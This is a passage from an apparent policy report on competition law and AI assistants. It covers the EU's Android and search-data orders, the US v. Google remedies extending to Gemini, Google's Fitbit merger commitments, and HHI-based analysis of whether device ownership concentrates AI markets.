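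As of December 2026, outsiders have almost no evidence of whether Google is complying, because none of the order's main deadlines has passed. The regular reports Google must send to the Commission are private. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that the order is binding but that specification proceedings can't lead to fines. To fine Google for missing a deadline or giving rivals poor access, the Commission would have to open a separate non-compliance investigation, and the fine could be up to 10% of the company's worldwide turnover. Outsiders will get their first chance to judge Google's compliance on 1 February 2027, when it must publish its draft certification terms and let rivals comment on them.

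## Antitrust cases on defaults, data and device makers

The European Commission could order Google to open Android without proving that Google had harmed anyone, because the DMA places the same duties on every gatekeeper. Under ordinary antitrust law in the United States, the government has to prove more to win a monopolisation case. It must show that a company holds monopoly power in a defined market and gained or kept it by excluding rivals, since a company may lawfully win a monopoly with a better product. The leading recent example is United States v. Google, which centred on defaults and user data. The case therefore shows what evidence a court requires before it accepts the claims people now make about AI assistants.

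### How Google's defaults broke the law

The Justice Department and eleven states sued Google over its search engine in October 2020, and a larger group of states led by Colorado followed. In August 2024, after a ten-week trial, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text adverts shown with search results. The Justice Department's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) sets out his findings to defend them on appeal.

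Google handled almost 90% of American searches in 2020, and nearly 95% of those on phones. Bing handled 6% overall and 1.3% on phones. Google's share was enough to show monopoly power, but it broke the law through its contracts. Google paid browser makers, phone makers and mobile networks a share of its advertising revenue to make it the only default search engine. By 2021 these payments came to $26.3 billion a year, almost four times everything else Google spent on search. Phone makers that wanted the Play Store, which is almost essential on an Android phone, also had to put Google's search box on the home screen and install Chrome.

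Mehta found that about half of all American searches went through places these contracts covered, and that people rarely change a default. Another 20% went through copies of Chrome that people downloaded themselves. Chrome also uses Google by default, but he did not count those searches as closed to rivals. His ruling condemned Google's deals with other companies, not its use of its own browser to promote its search engine.

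He also accepted that data gave Google an advantage. Google had used 13 months of user data to train one of its ranking signals, and Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect as much. Small search engines gained the most from extra data, so the contracts hurt them most. Their worse results attracted fewer users and less advertising, which left them less money to bid for the next default.

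Bing's history on Windows supports this. Microsoft's browser, Edge, uses Bing by default, and Mehta found that the extra searches had helped make Bing nearly as good as Google on desktop computers. Allcott and colleagues estimated that giving Bing Google's data now would barely change either company's market share. That seems to conflict with Mehta's finding, but he was judging the effect of more than a decade of contracts on companies' quality, income and willingness to invest.

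Google's default agreements also discouraged investment in search. Venture capitalists treated search as a "no fly zone". Neeva, a start-up founded by a former Google executive, built a working search engine but closed within four years, partly because it could not get good distribution. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022, which gave Apple a reason not to build its own search engine.

Mehta did not calculate how large Google would have been without the contracts. He relied on a 2001 ruling against Microsoft, in which the appeals court for Washington, D.C. held that nobody could confidently reconstruct a market without the monopolist's conduct, and that it was enough if the conduct reasonably appeared capable of contributing significantly to the monopoly. A government lawyer bringing a similar case about AI assistants would therefore not need to prove that a rival would have overtaken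 Gemini, but would need to prove monopoly power in some market and the share of users whom the contracts put out of rivals' reach.

### Google's case for reversal

Google appealed in January 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), Google accepted most of Mehta's facts in its opening brief in May but argued that they show it won on merit. Microsoft offered Apple all of Bing's advertising revenue to make Bing the default, but Apple expected to earn less than it did from Google because users would switch back. Mozilla switched its Firefox browser's default to Yahoo in 2014, lost searches and eventually returned to Google. Even on Windows computers, which come with Edge and Bing, 80% of searches go to Google.

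These are good examples, but they also fit the government's account. Apple may have preferred Google in 2021 partly because Google's contracts had kept Bing short of searches for years. The Windows figure shows that most people will leave a default they dislike, but also that Bing does much better on Windows than it does nationally. The government asks why Google would spend $26 billion a year on defaults that its rivals had no chance of winning. Google began paying Apple for exclusivity in 2005, after becoming concerned that Yahoo might replace it.

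Google's main legal objection is that Mehta misused the Microsoft test. Almost anything a successful monopolist does, including cutting prices, could help it keep its monopoly, so Google says a court must decide whether conduct was exclusionary before asking whether it mattered. The government replies that Mehta did this, because he excluded "competition on the merits" from his definition of exclusionary conduct and found that Google's partners renewed their contracts without seriously considering anyone else.

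The outcome of the appeal may depend on Google's contracts for Apple's Safari and Mozilla's Firefox. By Google's count, those browsers carry 28% of American searches, and Android devices carry another 19%. Google argues that if the appeals court finds the browser contracts lawful, the Android contracts cover too few searches to support the ruling alone, which the government disputes.

### What Google may still do with Gemini

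Mehta decided on remedies in September 2025 and made them binding on 5 December in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025). The judgment runs for six years, and most of it took effect in February 2026.

The order covers Google's AI products as well as its search engine. Suppose Samsung wants the Play Store on its next phone but would rather install ChatGPT than Gemini. Google can't withhold the Play Store or pay Samsung to leave ChatGPT off. It may pay Samsung to install Gemini, but only under a contract of a year or less, and it can't make its search payments depend on Samsung accepting Gemini too. Under similar terms, Google must leave Apple free to promote other search engines and AI products, and to choose a different default for Siri than for Safari.

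These terms probably don't apply to Apple's licence for Gemini, because they deal with placing Google's own products on devices. They also don't stop Google from making Gemini the default on its own Pixel phones.

Google must also give its competitors a one-time list of the web pages in its search index, with details such as when it last visited each page and how likely the page is to be spam. Competitors would still have to collect the pages themselves. Google must share the user data behind two of its search models at least twice, but not the models themselves. For five years, it must supply search results and adverts that competitors can show to their own users. In the first year, competitors may use Google's results for up to 40% of their American searches. The limit then falls, to push them to build their own systems.

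Only "qualified competitors" get this help, and they need adequate security, a plan to compete in search, and a new certificate every year. In his *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta wrote that OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo should find the annual renewal easy. But the order covers only searches that come from human users and excludes "synthetic queries". This could matter to OpenAI, because a chatbot often runs several searches of its own to answer one question.

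Mehta refused the government's most drastic requests. Under the standard he applied, a harsher remedy needs stronger proof that the illegal conduct caused the monopoly, and he found the proof too weak to make Google sell Chrome. He also declined to order a sale of Android if the other remedies failed. Picker's casebook *Antitrust* (2025) reprints the passage in which Mehta says that the government "overreached". Mehta could find Google liable without measuring the effect of its contracts, but the lack of that measurement helped Google avoid a breakup. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts three attempts by US enforcers to break up large technology companies, all of which failed.

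### Why a search case came to cover AI

Chatbots played almost no part in the 2023 trial. By the 2025 remedies hearing, they had become the most serious threat to Google's search engine. An Apple executive testified that AI companies might threaten Google more in the coming years than its existing rivals did. Mehta found that chatbots connected to a search index do much the same job as a search engine when people want information, although neither could fully replace the other. He feared that Google would promote Gemini with the same methods it had used for search.

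Mehta also had to decide which AI products the order would cover. The government wanted to include anything that uses generative AI, which would have covered the photo-editing features in Google Photos, while Google proposed a short list of specific products. Mehta settled on products that have, as one of their main functions, answering questions on a wide variety of topics from public information. The order therefore doesn't cover an AI tool that only removes strangers from photos.

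Google itself proposed applying the ban on exclusive contracts to AI products, but it objects to sharing data with AI companies. According to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026), it argues that their products "did not even exist" in the period that the lawsuit covers, and that they are succeeding without its help. The government points out that the remedy in the 2001 Microsoft case also covered newer technologies, and that the appeals court upheld it. Google's point about success is fair for OpenAI, but much weaker for a start-up that wants to build an assistant and has no search index.

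Competition from AI companies was also one reason for a milder remedy. The government had asked Mehta to ban all payments for default positions. He refused, mainly because a ban might hurt the companies that receive the money. He added that continued payments were easier to accept now that well-funded AI companies could compete with Google, but said he might reconsider if competition did not recover.

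This is the only part of the remedy that the government has appealed. Its October brief says it is not trying to revive the sale of Chrome, contrary to some reports in February. It argues that a court must first ask whether a remedy will restore competition, and may weigh effects on third parties only when choosing between remedies that would work. In a separate brief, the states say that without a ban Google can "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Eight economists, lawyers and technologists support the cross-appeal, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *US v. Google Amicus Brief*.

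A yearly auction favours whoever earns the most from each user, usually Google. But a ban would also stop OpenAI's strongest competitor from bidding for places on phones and cost Mozilla much of its income. If AI companies can afford to outbid Google, as Mehta suggested, one-year contracts may be enough. The next few renewals should provide some evidence.

The appeals court had not ruled by early December 2026. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December.

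Much of the data-sharing has not yet started. Google pays for a five-member Technical Committee that monitors the company and advises on privacy and security. At the end of July, the parties were still negotiating where committee members may work after they leave, according to a status report filed by the U.S. Department of Justice (2026). Mehta had earlier rejected Google's request to suspend the sharing during the appeal, calling the request premature because nobody had yet settled the licence terms, the privacy rules or who would qualify.

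### The EU's order to share search data

The European Commission reached a similar result under Article 6(11) of the DMA. On 16 July 2026, the same day as its Android order, it told Google how to share search data. Article 6(11) already required Google to give other search engines access to anonymised data, but the Commission thought Google's offer had been ineffective.

| | United States | European Union |
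|---|---|---|
| Why Google must share | a court found that it broke antitrust law | it is a gatekeeper |
| Data | basic facts about the search index once; user data behind two models at least twice | the data Google uses to optimise its own search, anonymised |
| Search results and adverts | supplied for five years | not included |
| Price | marginal cost | a formula in the decision |
| AI companies | eligible if they plan to compete in search | eligible if their chatbots offer search |
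| Who checks recipients | the government, with the Technical Committee | Google can check for serious security and privacy risks |
| Start | after certification and agreed safeguards | January 2027 |

The European Commission did not need to show that sharing the data would change anyone's market share, or that Google's data came from illegal contracts. This makes its order faster to issue but also means nobody has tested the reasoning in a trial. Google has challenged both this order and the Android order.

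The American order is probably more useful to a new chatbot, at least at first, because it includes finished search results. A start-up that receives anonymised records of what Europeans searched for and clicked still needs its own index before it can use them. Both measures help OpenAI, as the Android order does, which is reasonable if the purpose is to stop Google from extending its power in search to AI.

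### Google and Fitbit

Neither search order deals with data from a device's sensors. Google's purchase of Fitbit, whose wristbands and watches measure things like steps, heart rate and sleep, raised that issue. Google agreed in 2019 to pay $2.1 billion for the company, which had about 28 million active users. In a merger case, a regulator has to predict what the combined company could do and would gain by doing, but doesn't have to prove that anyone has done wrong.

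The Commission had three concerns, one about Google having more data and two about other companies' access to Fitbit data and Android. Health data could help Google target adverts even more precisely, which would make it harder for other advertising companies to compete. Google could also cut off the health apps and start-ups that received Fitbit users' data with the users' consent, or make Android work less well with other companies' smartwatches.

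The European Commission approved Google's purchase of Fitbit in December 2020 after Google made ten-year commitments. Google promised not to use Europeans' health data from Fitbit and other wrist-worn devices for advertising, to store it separately from its advertising data, and to let users refuse its use by other Google services. It also promised that health apps would keep free access through Fitbit's existing connection and that rival watches would keep the Android functions they needed. The Commission can extend the advertising commitment by up to ten more years. Australia's competition authority rejected similar promises because it doubted that anyone could monitor and enforce them, but Google completed the purchase in January 2021 while the authority was still investigating.

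The commitments still apply, and no authority seems to have announced that Google broke them. But Google has been moving Fitbit's customers to Google accounts, has stopped developing Fitbit smartwatches in favour of its own Pixel Watch, and has begun to replace Fitbit's connection for health apps with a new one. In 2023 the privacy group noyb filed complaints that Fitbit forced new European users to let it send their data outside the EU, which the merger commitments don't prevent.

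The commitments also reflect how people in 2020 expected health data to be used. They keep it out of Google's advertising but contain no similar ban on using it to develop AI. Google now offers some Fitbit owners a health coach built on Gemini. If a similar merger were proposed today, the Commission would probably ask about AI training too. Storing the data separately offers little protection once a model has learned from it.

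### Newer cases about AI assistants

In August 2025 Musk's companies X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Texas. They allege that by building only ChatGPT into the iPhone, Apple kept xAI's Grok from receiving requests from hundreds of millions of people, which would have helped Grok improve. They also allege that Apple favoured ChatGPT in its App Store. Apple and OpenAI reply that their agreement isn't exclusive. Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the case that autumn, without deciding who was right.

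The complaint follows the reasoning of the Google search case, but xAI has more to prove. Google's contracts covered about half of American searches, whereas most people reach ChatGPT through its own app or website, and anyone with an iPhone can install Grok. xAI would have to show that requests made through Siri are a large enough part of the market to matter. If Siri passed only a small share of its requests to ChatGPT, xAI probably lost too few users to matter.

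The Justice Department filed its own case against Apple in 2024, alleging that Apple protects its smartphone monopoly by limiting what rivals' watches, digital wallets and messaging apps can do on an iPhone. The case is closer than the search case to the complaint about phone assistants, because it concerns access to a device rather than payments for a default. A judge let it proceed in 2025, and it has not yet gone to trial.

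Meta's case concerns an app, WhatsApp. In October 2025 Meta changed the terms for businesses that use it so that from January 2026 companies like OpenAI could no longer offer general-purpose chatbots on the app, while Meta AI stayed. In December Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms, and the European Commission opened its own investigation. The Commission told Meta in February that it intended to impose interim measures, which are temporary orders to prevent harm during an investigation. In March Meta said it would let rival chatbots back onto WhatsApp in Europe for a year, for a fee.

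This is the clearest example so far of an AI developer shutting rival assistants out of something it owns. Meta says the chatbots strained a system it had built for businesses to talk to their customers. Regulators responded within months, while the American search case took five years to produce a remedy. But WhatsApp is so widely used in Europe that regulators could easily argue Meta was dominant, which would not be true of a company with a new device.

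### Why OpenAI's devices fall outside most of these rules

In the United States, a company may lawfully make both a device and its software. It generally has no duty to treat rivals' products equally on its own platform, according to an August 2026 column by the law firm Proskauer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, has not announced special rules for companies that own an operating system and the services on it. Proskauer expects the two agencies to ask whether the owner controls a route to customers that rivals can't realistically avoid, and whether it has used that control to exclude them. Before a merger, they ask whether the combined company could exclude rivals this way and would want to.

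If OpenAI's planned speaker ran only ChatGPT, Google could still reach the same household through its own speakers, phones or laptops. OpenAI's purchase of io raised little concern because io had only some engineers and an unreleased product, whereas Fitbit had millions of customers and years of their health records when Google bought it. Google also got into trouble over contracts such as the one paying Apple to make it the default search engine in Safari, but OpenAI can make ChatGPT the default on its own speaker without an agreement with anyone.

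OpenAI does not appear to be a gatekeeper under the DMA. The Commission presumes that a service is a gateway if, among other things, it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. The 30 million OpenAI phones in Kuo's forecast would not reach the user threshold even if Europeans bought them all. The Commission can designate a smaller service after a market investigation, but it would need evidence that the service is already entrenched or soon will be.

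There is a good case for leaving new device makers alone, because if OpenAI had to open its first speaker to Gemini, it would have less reason to build one, and Apple, Google and Amazon would face less competition. The risk is that OpenAI, already strong in assistants, could one day reserve ChatGPT's best features for people who buy its hardware. American law could treat that as illegal tying, but only if a court found that ChatGPT had market power. That would be hard to show while many people use several assistants, and Google says in its appeal that Mehta described the market for AI products as highly competitive.

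The EU's DMA could apply to OpenAI's devices because of ChatGPT. The services it covers include search engines and virtual assistants, and OpenAI has reported about 120 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search function alone. Article 6(7), the rule behind the Android order, covers features that a company controls through either an operating system or a designated assistant. If the Commission designated ChatGPT as an assistant, OpenAI might have to give rivals access to the microphone and camera of its speaker, even if it had sold few of them.

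## Whether device ownership concentrates AI markets

Owning devices could make one AI market more concentrated and another less so. Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold a market, so measuring it requires first deciding which products compete with each other.

### How the standard index works

Regulators usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. It runs from almost 0, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Under the merger guidelines that American regulators issued in 2023, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

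Suppose four companies, A, B, C and D, have 50%, 25%, 15% and 10% of the market for assistants. The HHI is

50² + 25² + 15² + 10² = 3,450.

Now B buys a phone maker. Nobody has changed assistant, so the HHI is still 3,450, although B can now decide what A's assistant may do on its phones. If B then gives A's assistant poor access and takes 10 points of market share from A, the HHI is

40² + 35² + 15² + 10² = 3,150.

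The market looks less concentrated, although foreclosure caused the change.

| What happens | A | B | C | D | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B buys a phone maker | 50 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 3,450 |
| B takes 10 points from A | 40 | 35 | 15 | 10 | 3,150 |
| B takes 25 points from A | 25 | 50 | 15 | 10 | 3,450 |
| B takes 35 points from A | 15 | 60 | 15 | 10 | 4,150 |
| B takes all of D's users instead | 50 | 35 | 15 | 0 | 3,950 |

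The HHI starts to rise only when B overtakes A, and it doesn't pass its original level until B is as dominant as A used to be. It would have moved the same way if B had won those users with a better assistant. It doesn't measure B's control of the phones or how easily users could go back to A. This is why competition authorities look beyond market shares when they review mergers, as the European Commission did when Google bought Fitbit.

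### Models, phones and glasses

To define a market, authorities ask what customers would switch to if a product became more expensive or worse, and the answer can greatly change a company's share. In its 2018 decision against Google over Android, the European Commission left Apple out of the market because Apple doesn't license iOS to other phone makers. That gave Google a share of more than 95%. With Apple included, Android's share is roughly 70% of the world's phones.

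| Market | Approximate shares | Approximate HHI |
|---|---|---|
| AI models for businesses, end of 2025 | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 2,800 |
| Phone operating systems | Android 70%, iOS 30% | 5,800 |
| Smartphones, 2025 | Apple and Samsung 20% each, Xiaomi 13% | 1,200 |
| AI glasses, first half of 2026 | Meta 81% | 6,600 |

The market for models is concentrated, but the leaders keep changing. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. The number of models rose from 22 to 453, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%. Eight developers now offer the best performance available at some price, up from two developers three years earlier, and they typically hold that position for only a few months.

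Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found similar turnover in usage data from Microsoft's cloud and OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. Open-source models cost 90% less than closed models of the same intelligence. But most firms still did most of their work with one model, and the economists think firms using several were mainly experimenting. Lower prices may not reduce bills, since the OECD points out that AI agents use far more tokens per task.

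Device ownership seems to have mattered little in this market, which Anthropic leads without making devices. If it concentrates any market, it is more likely to be the one for assistants.

### How big ChatGPT's lead is

Estimates of ChatGPT's market share in 2026 range from under half to 95%, depending on what is counted.

| What is counted | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Approximate HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
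| Visitors that assistants send to other websites, August | 95% | under 3% | not given | 9,000 |
| Sessions on six chatbots' websites and apps, September | over 81% | under 10% | under 10% | 6,700 |
| Visits to assistants' websites, October | 55.7% | 24.2% | 11.5% | 3,800 |
| People using the website or app, May | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | 3,100 |

The 95% figure comes from *ChatGPT représente désormais 95 % du trafic envoyé par les IA* (Loupia, 2026) and mostly reflects how often an assistant's users click on links. The session data come from EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). The last two rows come from *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (林, 2026), which cites the research firms Similarweb and Sensor Tower.

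ChatGPT's lead is smaller when researchers count people instead of usage, because its users spend more time with it. Huang (2026), in *State of AI 2026*, gives monthly averages per user of about 215 minutes for ChatGPT, 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. Counts of website visits also miss most AI use. Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think* estimates that 83% of AI use worldwide takes place in mobile apps. Graphite sells marketing services for AI search and acknowledges that it benefits from showing that AI use is large.

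None of these figures covers all of Google's AI use. Gemini's count of a billion monthly users excludes people who use AI Mode in Google Search, which has more than a billion of its own. If AI Mode counts as an assistant, Google may already reach more people than OpenAI.

Measured by website visits, concentration has fallen fast. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's market share falls to 68 percent as Gemini closes in* reports that ChatGPT's share dropped from 87.2% to 68% in the year to December 2025, while Gemini's rose from 5.4% to 18.2%. The HHI therefore fell from about 7,600 to 5,000, and by October 2026 it was about 3,800. But ChatGPT and Gemini resemble A and B in the example, because a leader without devices lost share to a company that controls most of the world's phones. The fall in the HHI could therefore reflect either healthy competition or the early stage of Google taking over the market.

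### Why Gemini grew

*Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026), by the American Economic Liberties Project, attributes Gemini's growth to Google's distribution. The group, which campaigns for stricter antitrust enforcement, says Gemini's share of the chatbot market has risen from 7% to nearly 30% since December 2024. It argues that Google is repeating what it did in search, by paying Samsung "enormous sums" to make Gemini the default assistant on Galaxy phones and by supplying the model behind Siri.

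The agreement with Apple can't explain much of this growth, because Gemini made much of its gain before the companies announced the deal, and the new Siri counts as Apple's assistant, not Google's. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) also casts doubt on the group's claim that Meta and Anthropic have retreated from competing for consumers. In August, Meta AI had 17.7% of daily chatbot app users in the United States, just ahead of Gemini's 17.2%. Claude had risen from 1.3% in December to 16.6% in July, before slipping to 14.4%.

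The payments to Samsung are a better argument, and some usage data supports it. Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, found that 87.4% of Gemini's app users were on Android in December 2025, compared with 62.5% of Claude's. On a typical day, 17% of Gemini's monthly users opened the app, compared with 43.5% for ChatGPT. This is what one would expect if many people had Gemini because it came with their phone. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) also credits Google's control of Search, Android and its office software.

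The rival explanation for Gemini's growth is that the product got better. Google also controlled Android throughout 2024, when Gemini had only about 5% of website visits, although Gemini was only beginning to replace the old Google Assistant on phones. Its growth came in bursts after new releases. Cohen and colleagues report that downloads of the Gemini app rose by 373% when Google launched Nano Banana, an image generator, in August 2025. PPC Land's *ChatGPT's lead shrinks as Gemini surges in AI traffic war* (2026) reports that Gemini went from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. Muppidi's *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up* reports that Gemini's share of downloads rose again after the release of Gemini 3 in November.

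Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* also reports that the average Gemini user spent about 11 minutes a day in the app in November 2025, more than twice as long as in March. Making an assistant the default on a device can get people to open it once, but it doesn't explain why they spend more time in it.

The places where Gemini grew also don't fit well with the explanation that distribution drove its growth. Similarweb found that between June 2025 and May 2026 Gemini's app grew more slowly in the United States than the apps of ChatGPT's other challengers, though owning Android should help most on phones. Huang attributes Gemini's gains in Europe, the United States, Japan and South Korea partly to Android, but iPhones are more popular than Android phones in the United States and Japan. Gemini's share of website visits then fell from about 27.8% in May 2026 to 24.2% in October,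 although Google's control of Android hadn't weakened. These figures probably understate Gemini's use on Android, where people can use it without opening the app.

Evidence from model releases doesn't prove that quality drives use either. Cohen and colleagues warn that new models bring publicity and that launches often overlap. Total daily use of AI assistants grew by an average of 13.7% in the 30 days after a major launch, whichever company made it.

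Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing Android and iPhone owners in the same country. Suppose the share of iPhone owners using Gemini rose from 10% to 18% in a year, and the share of Android owners from 20% to 35%. Android's defaults couldn't have caused the 8-point rise on iPhones, so a better model or more publicity probably did. If those also added 8 points among Android owners, Google's control of the phone would account for the other 7 points of their rise.

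Android owners may like Google more, so comparing similar Android phones would be better still. Samsung made its phones' side button open Gemini starting with the Galaxy S25 in early 2025, and a researcher could compare the S25's first buyers with people who had bought the previous model a few months earlier.

Europe will provide two more tests. If Gemini loses market share in the EU, but not elsewhere, after Google opens Android to rival assistants in 2027, its privileged access to Android mattered. If ChatGPT keeps more of its users on European iPhones, which lack the new Siri, than on iPhones in other countries, a phone maker's own assistant takes users from its rivals.

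Until someone publishes data that could settle the question, the most likely explanation for Gemini's growth is that it needed both a good model and Google's distribution. Distribution did little while the model was weak, and the improved model spread faster because Google could put it in front of billions of people.

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Some economists expect AI models to become concentrated whoever owns the devices. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. In symbols, if C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, then

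C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂).

Railways are the classic example of a natural monopoly, because a second track between the same towns costs a great deal and carries no additional passengers. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that the most capable AI models are similar because they cost a lot to train and little to run, the first company to the market gains an advantage, and chips and skilled staff are scarce. They expected intense competition among less capable models. They also warned that a dominant developer could extend its power into the products built on its model, and that it might need to be regulated like a public utility.

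Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, they argue that a developer can spend far less than the leader and still come close, because the cost of training a model of a given quality halves about every eight months and doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing power. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model for just over $5 million, while GPT-4, an older and weaker model, had cost OpenAI more than $100 million.

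Goldstein and Salib also argue that training costs are small compared with the market. As a rough illustration, they put training at $1 billion, the cost of running the model for its users at $5 billion, and revenue at over $10 billion. Strictly speaking, one firm would still be cheaper on these numbers. It would spend $6 billion to serve everybody, while two firms would spend $7 billion because each has to train a model. But the waste is modest, and n equal firms can all cover their costs if

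(10 − 5) ÷ n ≥ 1,

which leaves room for five. If competition cut revenue to $7 billion, there would be room for only two. If each firm had to spend $5 billion on training and research, there would be room for one even at the original prices. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether the cost of staying near the frontier grows faster than the market.

Their third argument is that user data no longer drives progress, because developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning in virtual environments that their engineers build. This fits the evidence from search engines, but Cursor's small gains from its customers' behaviour suggest the claim may be too strong for agents.

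In *Contested Ground*, Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025) also doubt that one firm will come to dominate AI as happened in search. They reason that assistants don't connect users with one another, that companies find it hard to learn automatically from long conversations, and that good models aren't free. The last reason is weaker for consumers, since Cohen and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of ChatGPT's users never pay. Asoni and colleagues add that assistants that rely on personal data could bring back the forces that concentrated the search market. Three of the four researchers have advised technology companies, including Microsoft, on antitrust, and Farronato later joined an advisory council at Anthropic.

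### Control across several layers

Even if models aren't a natural monopoly, a company could gain power by combining them with devices and other products. Goldstein and Salib leave vertical integration out of their analysis, saying that its effect on market power is hard to predict. Their example is Google's AI chips, which brought competition to a market that Nvidia dominated.

Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, as Radsch does, that looking at one market at a time misses the problem. Several AI models may depend on the same cloud provider, chip supplier or route to customers, so a few firms can control a market with many products. Ten assistants with 10% of users each would give an HHI of only 1,000, but if they all reached people through Android or iOS, Google and Apple could decide what each may do.

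The markets for AI inputs are already more concentrated than the market for AI models. According to the OECD, three companies had 74% of the cloud market in 2023, and Nvidia had 90% of the market for the graphics chips that run AI. Some of Google's competitors also rely on Google. The American Economic Liberties Project says Anthropic has committed to spending $200 billion on Google's cloud services and chips, and that Meta uses Gemini so heavily that Google has imposed limits.

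Anthropic's dependence on Google doesn't by itself give Google control, because Google would lose a great deal of money by cutting off a customer worth $200 billion, and Anthropic also buys from Amazon. Marciniak reviews other people's research and doesn't measure how often companies abuse such positions. He identifies a risk that isn't visible in market shares, and Meta's exclusion of rival chatbots from WhatsApp shows that the risk is real.

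A company with several businesses can also afford to give its assistant away. Cohen and colleagues estimate that in December 2025 Google earned about 60 cents a year from each daily user of the Gemini app, compared with $9 for ChatGPT and nearly $28 for Claude. Google could accept earning so little because Gemini helps protect more than $260 billion a year in advertising revenue. The researchers think companies that only sell AI can't match this subsidy indefinitely. OpenAI has since started earning money from adverts, which Similarweb estimates now appear in about 26% of ChatGPT's responses.

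This advantage comes from Google's search business more than from Android. Device ownership probably threatens competition most when the owner also has a large business like search to protect.

### A third phone maker

An AI developer that builds a phone with its own operating system adds a competitor to Android and iOS. If phones split 70% to 30% between those two, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, is 5,800. If the newcomer took 5% of the market, drawing from each in proportion to its share, the HHI would fall to about 5,260. At 1.5%, the largest share that Kuo's forecast for OpenAI implies, it would fall to about 5,630. If OpenAI built its phone on Android, as most phone makers do, it would add a brand but leave Google's share of operating systems unchanged.

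An AI developer that starts selling phones could block rival assistants on them, but this would do little harm while it had few customers. With 5% of phones, it could put at most 5% of phone users out of rivals' reach, compared with roughly 70% for Google, and most of those users could still use another assistant on a laptop.

Entering the phone market is very hard. Microsoft's Windows phones never won more than a few percent of the world market, partly because developers didn't want to write apps for a system with so few users, and few people wanted a phone without those apps. Amazon gave up on its Fire Phone after about a year. A phone with an assistant that can do things on the web for its owner might need fewer apps, which would make entry easier than it was for Microsoft. That would not help if companies block such agents, as Amazon is trying to do. OpenAI's speaker has a better chance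 of increasing competition soon, because it needs no app store and would compete with Amazon, Google and Apple in a much smaller market.

A successful phone from the leading AI developer would make the market for assistants more concentrated. Suppose A, the leader in the earlier example, launched a popular phone and used it to take 10 points from B. The HHI for assistants would rise from 3,450 to 4,150, while the phone market became less concentrated. That may be a good trade as long as people can still install any assistant on an Android phone or an iPhone, because there is less competition between phones than between assistants. It would be a bad trade if ChatGPT's best features worked only on OpenAI's phone and most people felt they had to buy it.

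## Whether device ownership changes governments' leverage over AI firms

The EU can order Google to open Android to rival assistants, but it can't order Google or Apple to offer Europeans an assistant. A company that dislikes a country's rule can withhold its product there, and the government then has to explain to voters why they can't have it. Each side therefore has leverage over the other. A government's leverage is the most burdensome demand that a firm would rather obey than refuse, and a firm's leverage is the harm it can do to a government, or to the people that government answers to, by withholding something they want.

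A firm that receives a demand can obey, at a cost of C. It can carry on regardless and risk a penalty F, which the government manages to impose with probability p. Or it can withdraw the product and lose W, the profit it would have made in that country. It obeys only if

C < p × F and C < W.

A phone maker can avoid a fine for refusing to open its assistant to rivals by not offering the assistant in the regulator's region. If opening the assistant there would cost €500 million and refusing carried an even chance of a €30 billion fine, the expected fine would be thirty times the cost of complying. But if leaving the assistant out of the region would cost the company only €300 million, it would do that instead, and doubling the fine would not change its decision.

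How making devices affects a government's leverage over an AI firm depends on how much the devices rely on the firm's AI. Apple can sell an iPhone without its newest assistant, so it loses little by withholding only the assistant. OpenAI's speaker would be nearly useless without ChatGPT, so OpenAI would have to give up all its speaker sales in a country to withhold ChatGPT from speakers there. A government should therefore have more leverage over a company whose device exists to run its AI than over a phone maker that has added AI to a popular phone.

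Governments can also stop goods at the border. In October 2024 Indonesia barred sales of the iPhone 16 because Apple had not met its rules on local content. The phone went on sale there the following April, after Apple promised to invest more in the country. Indonesia can block websites too, but getting round a block is easier than importing phones in large numbers.

### App stores as enforcement points

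Some people argue that integration helps oversight because regulators have only a few companies to watch, can see and test the products, and can use app stores and operating systems to enforce rules on other companies' software. Governments have tried this last method most often.

In April 2024 Congress gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, until 19 January 2025 to sell its American business. After that date, app stores and hosting companies that kept serving the app faced fines of up to $5,000 per user. Apple and Google removed TikTok on 18 January. The government had to deal with only a few large American companies and didn't need ByteDance's cooperation.

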